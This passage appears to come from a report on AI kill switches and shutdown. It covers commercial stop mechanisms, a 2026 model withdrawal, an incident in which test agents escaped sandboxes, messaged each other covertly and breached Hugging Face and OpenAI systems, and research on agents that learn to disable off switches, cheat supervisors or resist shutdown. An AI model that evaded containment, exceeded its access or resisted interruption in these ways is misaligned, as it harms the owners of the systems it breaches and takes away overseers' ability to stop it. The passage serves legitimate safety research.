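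Commercial kill switches combine these measures. TechTarget describes a "hard stop" that cuts an agent's network connections, ends its running software and revokes its keys at once. A milder "session quarantine" suspends one troublesome thread of work without crashing the agent, so the operator can resume it later. TechTarget also recommends sending the stop command directly to the agent's software instead of having the software check for it at intervals. If the software checked once a minute, the agent could keep acting for up to a minute after somebody pressed the button.

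The command might also fail to arrive, if the network is down, for instance. TechTarget proposes that the agent switch to a locked or limited mode whenever it loses contact with the kill switch. This is a dead man's switch in software, and like Petrie's licensed chips, it works only if somebody has built it in beforehand. TechTarget says such switches have no overarching design standard, so each business has to fit one to its own agents.

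MuleSoft's kill switch can halt anything from a single request to a whole company account. Suppose a manufacturer has an agent that buys its supplies. Halting a request might block one suspicious order, and halting a session might end the agent's work for one employee. Halting the agent would stop all its purchasing, and halting the account would stop every agent the manufacturer runs through the product.

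An operator needs less information to make a broader stop. Someone who can't tell which of fifty agents is leaking data can halt the whole account, though this also stops the other forty-nine. According to Axios, MuleSoft claims that its stop works even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for credentials the product controls, but an operator can't block a credential without knowing that the agent has it.

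### What has to stop

An operator with all these tools still has to decide what to use them on. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent has started two helper agents to compare prices, scheduled a weekly order for steel, and placed an order for copper this morning. Ending the purchasing agent's process might leave the helper agents, both orders, and the model itself in place.

A popular model runs as a great many instances, which are copies loaded into the memory of computers that are answering requests. No single instance is "the AI", and stopping some of them may achieve little. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds* points out that financial firms pay for systems that restart elsewhere when a data centre fails, and that these systems work just as well when someone shuts the data centre down deliberately.

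All four software stops leave the stored weights intact. This is useful if the stop was a mistake, but any fault in the model will still be there after a restart.

The operator of a robot that keeps learning must also choose which weights to restart it from. The latest weights include what it learned just before the stop, possibly including the fault. An older saved copy may be free of the fault but will lack everything useful the robot has learned since. If the robot shares its updates with others of its kind, stopping it won't remove the fault from them. Ending the process that runs the model may not stop the robot's body, because the motors can have their own controllers that are still carrying out the last command.

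Helper agents are separate processes, perhaps with their own credentials, and operating systems generally let a process outlive the one that started it. A developer can arrange for helpers to end with their parent, or give them credentials that expire when the parent's do. Otherwise, the operator needs a record of which agent started which, especially if the helpers run on another company's cloud service.

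Finally, stopping the agent does not stop the steel and copper orders. Perez observes that a halted agent leaves behind tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent, and that a clean stop must close each of them. An ordinary scheduling program will place the steel order every Monday even if no copy of the model is running. The supplier already has the copper order, and reaching a safe state includes deciding whether to cancel such unfinished transactions.

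A-Team Insight recommends that firms keep inventories of where their AI systems run, what data and tools they can use, what identities they act under, and which business processes they can affect. Operators should be able to freeze task queues separately from switching off the model. A firm could draw up this inventory without knowing whether its model was a neural network, but it would need a new one for every deployment.

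### June 2026: withdrawing a model from everyone

The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows how a software stop works on a language model served from data centres. Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners working on cyber defence.

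On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The officials then spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down.

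That deadline passed with the models still running. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a written order barring every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the order came from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order but complied.

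The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded the stop with a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. At 9:57 p.m. the model replied as usual. At 9:59 p.m. he received an error message saying that Fable 5 was not available and suggesting another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's service was therefore still running, but it no longer offered Fable 5.

The cut-off came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the written order. That delay is a poor measure of the switch's speed, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other company officials were also talking to the administration after they learned of the export rules. Willison's log shows only that the change took effect within about a minute of reaching his account.

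Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available because its systems could distinguish between models. A stop can be only as selective as the information the system holds about its users, and nobody had designed this one to distinguish users by nationality.

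The government could order the stop, but it relied on Anthropic to carry it out. The government also decided when access could resume. On June 26 it approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On June 30 it lifted the controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic began restoring the model worldwide the next day. Although one company controlled the model, users could reach it through several services, and access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds had to be re-enabled separately.

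The stop left the underlying model intact. Anthropic brought it back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests of the kind Amazon had reported. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce. Technically, though, the stop did what a kill switch should. It reached every user and lasted as long as the order did, and the company could reverse it.

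### July 2026: stopping an intrusion from unknown agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face the following month were spread across many separate test runs and had reached several outside services. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability in virtual computers that were supposed to be isolated. Because it ran the tests itself, it could have stopped the agents from making further decisions at any time by ending the test runs.

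OpenAI had an early opportunity to intervene. Its technical report on the incident describes an alert on June 27, which responders traced to agents in one of these tests. The agents were misusing an internal service that supplied software packages, and were leaving one another messages there. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

On July 5, after the agents' activity crashed the service, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. These were the conventional measures Perez describes, and they ended the agents' access through the routes OpenAI knew about. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7. By the next day, agents had reached the internet by another route and were leaving messages again.

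The main model involved came from training runs in which agents had already used such a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) found that unauthorised communication had become more frequent during one of those runs. Rebuilding the service had wiped the messages but could not remove a habit the model had learned, because the habit was stored in the model's weights.

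Between July 11 and July 13 the agents compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and, as it reported on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, removed their footholds, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the credentials they had taken. It could do all this without knowing which model the agents used or who owned them.

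Hugging Face's stop worked completely on its own systems, but the agents kept running elsewhere. From July 13 to July 19 they targeted OpenAI's internal network, where they eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster.

On July 19 a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and the company began stopping the test runs. The next day it asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials found during the investigation. It then realised that its own agents were probably behind the intrusion, told Hugging Face, and took what the technical report calls initial containment measures. On July 21 OpenAI announced its involvement and confirmed that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own infrastructure before the two companies' teams connected (OpenAI, 2026).

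Responders also had to find out how many agents there were. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that people believed there were only one or two attackers until the research institute METR published its count in August. An operator who believed this might have ended two processes and assumed the attack was over.

OpenAI deactivated the research model that had done most of the work, encrypted its weights and restricted researchers' access to them. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and the company reported no effect on the availability of those products. The same weights could be too dangerous to run in one program and acceptable in another, so "stop the model" would have been the wrong instruction for GPT-5.6 Sol.

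After the test runs ended, work remained on four other services. The agents had used an account on each, one to relay traffic and another to store data. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners. Ending an agent's process does not delete files it has left on other people's computers or change the password of an account it has entered.

The July case qualifies Perez's claim that ordinary measures will stop the program whatever the model produces. Revoking a credential makes it useless to any agent, however clever, but the agents in this case found other people's credentials exposed on the internet and used those instead. A less capable model might have been unable to continue once it lost its own. Software stops don't depend on a model's architecture, but an operator may need more of them for a more capable model.

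### Released weights and copies that nobody can count

OpenAI could eventually end the agents' activity because it was running the models itself. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know whether the attackers were using a hosted model or an open-weight one. If the model had been open-weight, there might have been no company that could cut off the attackers' access to it.

When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it first tried leading commercial models. The analysis required sending them large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, where no provider could refuse a request. Running a model this way would have been just as useful to the attacker.

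Anyone running a copy of an open-weight model can stop it by ending its process. A cloud company can close the account of a customer who is running one on rented machines. The developer can withdraw the official download, but this only prevents new downloads from that source. Nobody has a list of everyone who has a copy, and owners can pass copies on without telling anyone.

*Environments for killing AIs (2013)*, an essay published on a discussion forum, compares killing an AI that deliberately spreads copies of itself to eradicating a pirated film. Finding the file that people use to locate the download doesn't reveal who has downloaded it, and a studio would have to purge the film from every one of their computers. The essay argues that not even the AI would know where all its copies had ended up. When a developer publishes a model's weights, people spread the copies, and they may have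 done so long before anyone has a reason to stop the model.

The essay also discusses switching off every computer in the world at once and restarting each from a clean disk. Even if all governments agreed, this would take days. Hospitals could keep running on their own power supplies, some people would reinstall old files from memory sticks, and others would refuse because they suspected a conspiracy. The AI could start again from a single copy that survived in any of these ways.

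The essay dealt with this problem by lowering the standard for success. It defined "killing" an AI as depriving it of the ability to be a threat, which may not require finding every copy. A program that needs a lot of computing power could be kept away from the machines that matter most. The essay estimated that these were on about a million local networks, such as those of offices and universities, and suggested that monitoring software on each network could cut off any computer that behaved suspiciously. It admitted that it had no good answer to who could be trusted to watch them all. A reader objected that a rogue AI would probably find another way back online, given how hard the essay said copies are to remove.

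The estimate is out of date, and the amount of computing a dangerous model needs has changed since 2013. But the lower standard is the only realistic one for an open-weight model that many people have downloaded. It also shifts attention from the computers that run the copies to the services the copies use. An agent running on a private computer still needs a bank to move money and an email service to send messages, and either can close its account.

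Hugging Face's response in July was a stop of this kind, and it would have worked equally well against agents running on published weights. But it protected only Hugging Face, so any other service the agents tried would have had to notice them and shut them out itself.

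## What being interrupted teaches a learning system

Hardware and software stops mostly work regardless of how an AI learns. But if the AI keeps learning while people use the switch, its learning algorithm determines whether it learns to avoid being stopped again.

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation (the state), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the learning algorithm keeps adjusting the policy to raise the total reward. Later rewards usually count for a little less than immediate ones.

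Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, because the outdoor job matters more. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is then at most 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though nobody meant to change which job mattered more.

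The hard part of making an agent safely interruptible is training it so that it doesn't learn to avoid deactivation. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". They therefore called typical press descriptions of this research misleading, such as the World Economic Forum's *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence*.

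### Interruptions as forced actions

The warehouse robot goes wrong because its learning algorithm treats the shutdown as part of the task, like a locked door. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, which overrides its choice of action. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- an interruption rule, I, which takes the agent's history so far and returns a number from 0 to 1 (it might return 1 when an operator sends a signal, or when a robot gets too close to a cliff);
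- a probability, θ, that the agent obeys when the rule calls for an interruption;
- an interruption policy, which the agent follows while it obeys, such as stopping all motion or backing away from the cliff.

At each step, the chance that the agent takes a particular action is then:

θI × (its chance under the interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (its chance under the agent's own policy)

θ is less than 1, so the agent sometimes ignores the button, because an agent that always halts at the same spot can never find out what lies beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong also require θ to rise towards 1, so that the button becomes more reliable over time. One schedule that satisfies their proof is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, θ is about 0.93 after a million steps, so the agent would still ignore a held-down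 button on about one step in 14. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration. El Mhamdi and colleagues use similar schedules. They point out that these allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that θ could rise faster in practice.

An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy, the one it follows when nobody overrides it, still approaches the best policy for the original task. For every interruption rule and interruption policy, there must be some schedule for raising θ to 1 under which this holds. Such an agent eventually acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

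### Why Q-learning ignores the button and Sarsa doesn't

Orseau and Armstrong apply this definition to two standard algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate for the latest action part of the way towards a new target:

- Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]
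- Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ discounts later rewards. The rules differ only in how they value the next state. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among the actions available there, regardless of which one the agent takes. Sarsa (short for state, action, reward, state, action) uses the estimate for a′, the action the agent takes next. If an operator forces that action, Sarsa uses its estimated value to update the estimate for the previous step. Q-learning also learns from the result of the forced action, but uses it to update only that action's estimate.

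The following example is invented for illustration. A delivery robot can take a long route, which pays 6, or a short route through a corridor. In the corridor it can carry on, which pays 10, or halt, which pays 0. On half of its trips through the corridor, an operator presses a button that forces it to halt. Leaving out discounting, the estimates settle as follows:

| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
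| Carrying on in the corridor | 10 | 10 |
| Halting in the corridor | 0 | 0 |
| Taking the short route | 10 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 |
| Taking the long route | 6 | 6 |
| Route the robot chooses | Short | Long |

The difference comes from how each algorithm updates its estimate. Suppose both value the short route at 10, and α is 0.1. After one interrupted trip, Sarsa's estimate falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, while Q-learning's stays at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10.

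Now suppose the robot can disable the button, which reduces its reward by 1, so that the short route reliably gives 9. With Sarsa, the robot will learn to disable the button, because 9 is better than the 6 it gets on the long route. With Q-learning, it will leave the button alone, because it values the short route at 10 even with the button working. The Q-learning robot doesn't treat its operator as an obstacle, but its average reward is only 5 a trip, less than it would get on the long route.

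Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by changing one term. When someone forces an action, their "Safe Sarsa" draws a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the forced action. In the example, an interrupted trip would then usually count as if the robot had continued, and the value of the short route would approach 10 as the robot explored less.

### Whether there is a general recipe

The repair suggests judging each action by what the agent would do next if left alone. To see whether this could work for much more capable systems, Orseau and Armstrong studied an idealised agent that no computer could run. It has a list of every computable deterministic environment and follows the best policy for the first one that fits its experience, with occasional bursts of random exploration. They made two small changes to the agent, one of which made it explore more often, and proved that the modified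 version is safely interruptible in a weak sense, meaning that any loss from its own policy, compared with the best one, shrinks to zero when averaged over time. This is a counterexample to the idea that any sufficiently intelligent reward-seeker must learn to resist interruption, but it doesn't give engineers a way to build one that won't.

Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible, and give policy search as an example. A policy-search algorithm adjusts the policy directly, often according to the total reward from a whole attempt, so it may have no next-action term for the recipe to replace. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls the guarantee "algorithm-specific and asymptotic", where "asymptotic" means that it holds only in the limit of endless learning. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a finite number of states, each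 reachable from every other, and a delivery robot on a real street meets neither condition.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) replaced the interruption scheme with a more general function that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's whole policy. This function covers stop buttons, action filters, worn-out motors, and supervisors who inspect a policy before letting it act. They proved that Q-learning ignores all such modifications, as does a version of Sarsa with the same update as Safe Sarsa. Algorithms that search for the policy with the highest actual reward take the modifications into account. They may learn to steer towards situations where nobody intervenes, or to behave in ways that avoid triggering an intervention.

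### The off-switch experiments

DeepMind researchers Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the theory in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, using a small simulated grid. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost one point for every step. The way to the goal led through a cell that had a 50 per cent chance of freezing the agent until the episode ended at 100 steps. The agent could make a detour to step on a button that disabled the interruption.

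They trained two then-recent algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions and did not press it, as the 2016 theory predicted.

Rainbow's result depended on which action the program recorded during an interruption. When the interruption replaced the agent's move to the left with a move up, the program had to record "up", and Leike and colleagues had to change their code to make it do so. If it had recorded "left", the interruption would have become part of the task again. The same mistake would spoil Q-learning in the delivery example, because half the attempts to carry on would seem to earn no reward and the value of the short route would fall to 5. So even with the right algorithm, the surrounding software has to give the learner a record of which actions were forced.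 A power cut in the middle of an action leaves no such record.

Langlois and Everitt later ran four algorithms on the same off-switch test and on another test from the 2017 set. In the second test, a bottle of whisky gives the agent a small reward but makes most of its moves after that random. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid for the whisky test and trained for 100 million steps.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
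|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated as in Safe Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated on the executed action | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies (a form of policy search) | Yes | No |

Every algorithm passed one test and failed the other. Those that ignored the stop button also ignored the whisky's effect on their control over their own movements. A designer can sometimes pass both tests by treating the operator's overrides as forced actions and the whisky's effects as part of the world, but must decide in advance which disturbances belong in each category. For a robot that keeps learning, an operator's stop and a failing motor might look much the same in the log.

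Langlois and Everitt concluded from these results that the difference depends on the objective an algorithm satisfies once it has finished learning. Leike and colleagues had earlier attributed it to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does. That explanation doesn't fit Sarsa with the safe update, which still learns about its own policy but ignored the off switch.

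In another of their experiments, the supervisor could be fooled. An agent chose whether to do a task in a simulation or for real. Cheating earned one point more than honest work in both settings, and real work earned two points more than simulated work. Before any real task, the supervisor ran the agent's policy in the simulation and, if it cheated there, aborted the real task with a three-point penalty. The agents trained by Q-learning and the safe version of Sarsa chose the real task, tried to cheat, and kept getting caught. Ordinary Sarsa produced an agent that stayed in the simulation and cheated there. Evolution strategies produced one that worked honestly in the simulation and cheated in reality, which earned the most. The outcome was the same in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that got caught arguably preferable despite their poor scores, because they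 make the flaw in the reward obvious.

### Several learners at once

Making each agent safely interruptible doesn't make a group of them safe. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, both still learning. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars down. Bob's car, behind him, learns that Adam doesn't brake when it follows very closely, because he is afraid of a collision. Adam then stops using his brakes, even though they still work. This can happen even if each car's algorithm would be safely interruptible on its own, because Bob's car learns from Adam's interruptions.

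Dynamic safe interruptibility, an alternative definition, requires that interruptions not prevent agents from exploring, and that what an agent learns from a given step not depend on how likely interruptions are. Agents that can observe everyone's actions meet this standard with Q-learning, because they can see which combination of actions led to which reward. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with four possible actions each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations to evaluate in every state.

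In practice, agents often learn only about their own actions, and El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Q-learning then no longer keeps interruptions from affecting what they learn. In their counterexample, two agents earn a point if they choose the same number, 0 or 1. If an operator keeps forcing the second agent to choose 1, the first learns that choosing 0 rarely earns a point. It can't distinguish the operator's effect from the game's rules.

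When several agents learn together, a signal can tell each of them whether any agent was interrupted during the latest step, so that they all leave that step out of their learning. If the agents ran on several companies' cloud services, those companies would have to share the signal whenever any of them intervened.

Deleting interrupted steps works in this model because an interruption depends only on the situation and the actions, not on what happens next. If people stopped a robot only after it had reached a particular place, deleting those steps would teach it that it never gets there. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to future work, warning that a network might learn too much from the situations that interruptions push it into.

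### Work since then

Other researchers have tried to avoid the problem. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes giving the agent simulated observations and rewards during an interruption, as if it were still doing its task. This requires simulating the agent's surroundings, so the designer must know what they are. In *Parenting* (2019), an agent learned from a human's preferences between clips of its behaviour. In a version of the off-switch world, its policy after 50 queries did not include pressing the button in any of 100 trials. The method relies on the human never preferring a clip in which the agent avoids interruption.

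Orseau and Armstrong left open the case of scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's stop at two every morning. A good agent should prepare for these by leaving its work in order, which an agent that expects no interruptions will not do. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) extends their scheme to drones. The extended version can represent scheduled stops and adds a rule for when a supervisor hands back control. It also assumes that once the drone is in service, every interruption takes effect, so the button no longer has to fail occasionally.

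Some robotics researchers want robots to learn from interruptions, which is the opposite of safe interruptibility. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses human interventions to teach robots, assuming that an expert's behaviour would not provoke any. If a person grabs the controls because a flying robot is about to crash, the robot should learn to fly better. But the warehouse robot should learn nothing when a person carries it in from the rain. The two aims conflict only when the learner can't tell a correction from a stop unrelated to its performance.

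The meaning of "interruptible" has shifted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines interruptibility as operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, using mechanisms that the agent can't tamper with. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) calls an agent interruptible if it adapts when a user changes the task partway through. A system could meet both definitions and still learn from being stopped how to avoid being stopped again.

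### When language models learn from interruptions

The 2016 result matters only for a system that learns from its interruptions. A language model in ordinary use does not, because its weights are fixed. For example, being withdrawn in June 2026 could not by itself have taught Fable 5 anything.

There are two ways a model could still learn from interruptions. A developer might later train it on records of interrupted sessions, or the agent program might keep a memory between sessions. If the memory includes a record that the operator halted the last job when the agent opened the payroll system, the model could read it next time and change its approach without any change to its weights. The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa don't apply to this kind of learning.

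The effect of interruption during training depends on the stage. At first, a language model learns to predict existing text, so it takes no actions that could be interrupted. Later, as *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) notes, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning that rewards the outcome of a task. The usual methods are policy gradients, which make actions from successful attempts more likely and actions from failed attempts less likely. A2C, which learned to press the button in the gridworld, is one such method. Leike and colleagues say that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes makes them so.

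Such training would teach a language model to avoid interruptions only if somebody interrupted some of its attempts, those attempts counted as failures, and the model sometimes did something that prevented the interruption. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* offers some evidence on the third condition, from experiments on whether models switch to a different action when the familiar one stops working. When switching was rare in the data that a model first learned from, reinforcement learning made it even rarer. By the same reasoning, a model that never tries to get round a stop would receive no reward for doing so, but one that occasionally tried and succeeded might do it more often.

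A mild form of interruption may already be common in training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found that the systems it covered stopped either on an external signal, such as a checker confirming the answer, or after a fixed number of steps. If an attempt scores nothing when it runs out of steps, the model has an incentive to finish sooner. This incentive is harmless as long as the model cannot raise the step limit.

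Developers could leave interrupted attempts out of training, but they would lose evidence of the agent's mistakes, because people mostly interrupt an agent when it is doing something wrong. They could instead score each interrupted attempt as if it had continued. This avoids teaching the model to dodge interruptions but requires an estimate of how the attempt would have ended. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further with any algorithm, so the developer can't guarantee either precaution.

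Even perfect precautions would address only what a system learns from past stops. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky classes this as a subproblem of corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown. An agent that can foresee a shutdown might plan to prevent it even if it has never been shut down before.

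## Designs that make an AI accept shutdown through its preferences

Several researchers have tried to remove an agent's reason to resist shutdown by specifying what the agent should prefer. Their designs don't mention chips, cloud accounts or kinds of neural network, so they seem to offer a kill switch that would suit any AI.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) divides the task into three parts. The agent should shut down when somebody presses a button, it should neither prevent nor cause the button press, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The third part makes the task hard, because an agent that never does anything satisfies the other two.

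An AI's preferences affect whether it can be shut down only when it knows about its off switch and can interfere with it, for instance by copying itself to another server. Thornley's example of an AI that is easy to shut down is MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did.

### Why most goals give a reason to avoid shutdown

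Staying in operation helps an agent achieve almost any goal, whatever hardware or learning method it uses. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off on the way, even without a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to curing a disease or making paperclips.

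Programming an agent with a shutdown routine does not remove its incentive to avoid shutdown. According to *Utility indifference*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, a paperclip-making agent that can edit its own code would delete such a routine if it predicted that the routine would result in fewer paperclips. The agent therefore has to want to keep the routine.

Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that most goals favour staying on. Their argument starts with any reward function (the rule that assigns rewards to states) under which shutting down is best. If the reward for being off is swapped with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to, shutting down is no longer best, provided the agent cares enough about the future. More such states allow more swaps, so a smaller share of reward functions favours shutdown. Krakovna and Kramár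 used this argument in 2023 to predict how a trained agent would behave in unfamiliar situations.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that their argument treats every reward function consistent with the training as equally likely, when real training makes some more likely than others. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either, even if it has never encountered one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) contains a similar objection to earlier work by Turner and colleagues, that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how the agent will behave.

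Thorstad also points out that an agent may have several goals. If one of them is to respect people's wishes, staying on may help with the coffee goal but be worse for the agent's goals overall. These objections weaken the prediction that advanced AI will resist shutdown. But they don't remove the incentive to stay on, and a designer who wants a guarantee still has to make sure something outweighs it.

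### Making the agent indifferent to the button

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong proposed cancelling the incentive by correcting the agent's utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a number. The agent has a normal utility function, U_N, for its ordinary work and a shutdown utility function, U_S, which is highest when it halts cleanly. It follows U_N unless somebody presses the button, in which case it follows U_S.

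Without a correction, such an agent would try to control the button. If it expects 100 from its work and 5 from halting, it gains 95 by preventing a press. If the numbers were reversed, it would gain by pressing the button itself or provoking people to press it. Armstrong therefore adds a term, θ, to the utility of being shut down:

- if nobody presses the button, U = U_N;
- if somebody presses it, U = U_S + θ, where θ = max E[U_N] − max E[U_S].

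Here max E is the highest expected utility the agent could achieve. In the example, θ is 95, so halting is worth 5 + 95 = 100, the same as continuing to work.

According to Arbital, Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found a flaw in this proposal. Suppose the agent considers deleting its shutdown routine. It could then no longer halt cleanly after a press, and the most it could expect from U_S might be −50. But θ would rise to 150, so the total would still be 100. The agent loses nothing by deleting the routine, so it will do so if this helps its normal work even slightly. If the agent instead ignores future changes in θ, it will disapprove of its future versions, which will use a different θ.

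Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a two-step version in which the agent acts, learns whether somebody has pressed the button, and acts again. The correction depends on the first action, a:

θ(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

If p is the probability of a press, the expected utility of the first action is then:

(1 − p) × E[U_N | no press, a] + p × (E[U_S | press, a] + θ(a)) = E[U_N | no press, a]

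Both p and U_S have disappeared. The agent has no incentive to change the chance of a press, as intended, but it also chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working or to build the shutdown behaviour into any successor it creates.

The agent may even misuse the button. Arbital's example uses a variant that treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25 per cent, but the same problem arises here. An asteroid is 99 per cent likely to hit the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. Its normal goal counts only the futures without a press, and in all of those the asteroid misses. The agent therefore rates the plan as excellent, though it does nothing to stop the asteroid. Later proposals try to break this link between the button and other events, but according to Arbital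 they probably have faults of their own, and the problem remains open.

### The off-switch game

The computer scientists Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, took a different approach. They gave the robot a reason to want the switch to work. In their game, a robot's only goal is to maximise a human's utility, but it isn't sure what the human wants. It has an action in mind and can do one of three things:

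- carry out the action at once, bypassing the off switch;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the human knows which it is and never makes a mistake, the payoffs are:

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
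|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human will stop the action only if it is bad, so the decision gives the robot information about its goal.

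This design works only if the robot treats a press of the off switch as evidence about whether its action is good. If it thought presses were random, it would expect them to be just as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, so waiting for a possible press would never be better than both acting immediately and switching itself off.

But if the human chooses wrongly with probability e, good actions go ahead with probability 1 − e and bad ones with probability e. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4, this is 2, the same as acting at once. At higher error rates, the robot does better by bypassing the switch.

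In this example, the threshold equals the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action, so a more confident robot needs a more reliable human before it will wait. A robot that was 95 per cent sure would expect 9 from acting and 9.5 − 10e from waiting, so it would wait only for a human who erred less than 5 per cent of the time.

Sometimes a robot should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the robot then has to judge who can be trusted with the switch. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds that people may find an advanced AI hard to assess, or may keep it running because they like its benefits.

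*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI that can each have private information. Giving either one more information may make the AI wait for the human's decision more often or less often, so better-informed operators don't always get a more obedient AI.

### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

Ryan Carey raised a more basic objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game. In the game, the robot's willingness to wait depends on its beliefs about what people want, and programmers may get those beliefs wrong.

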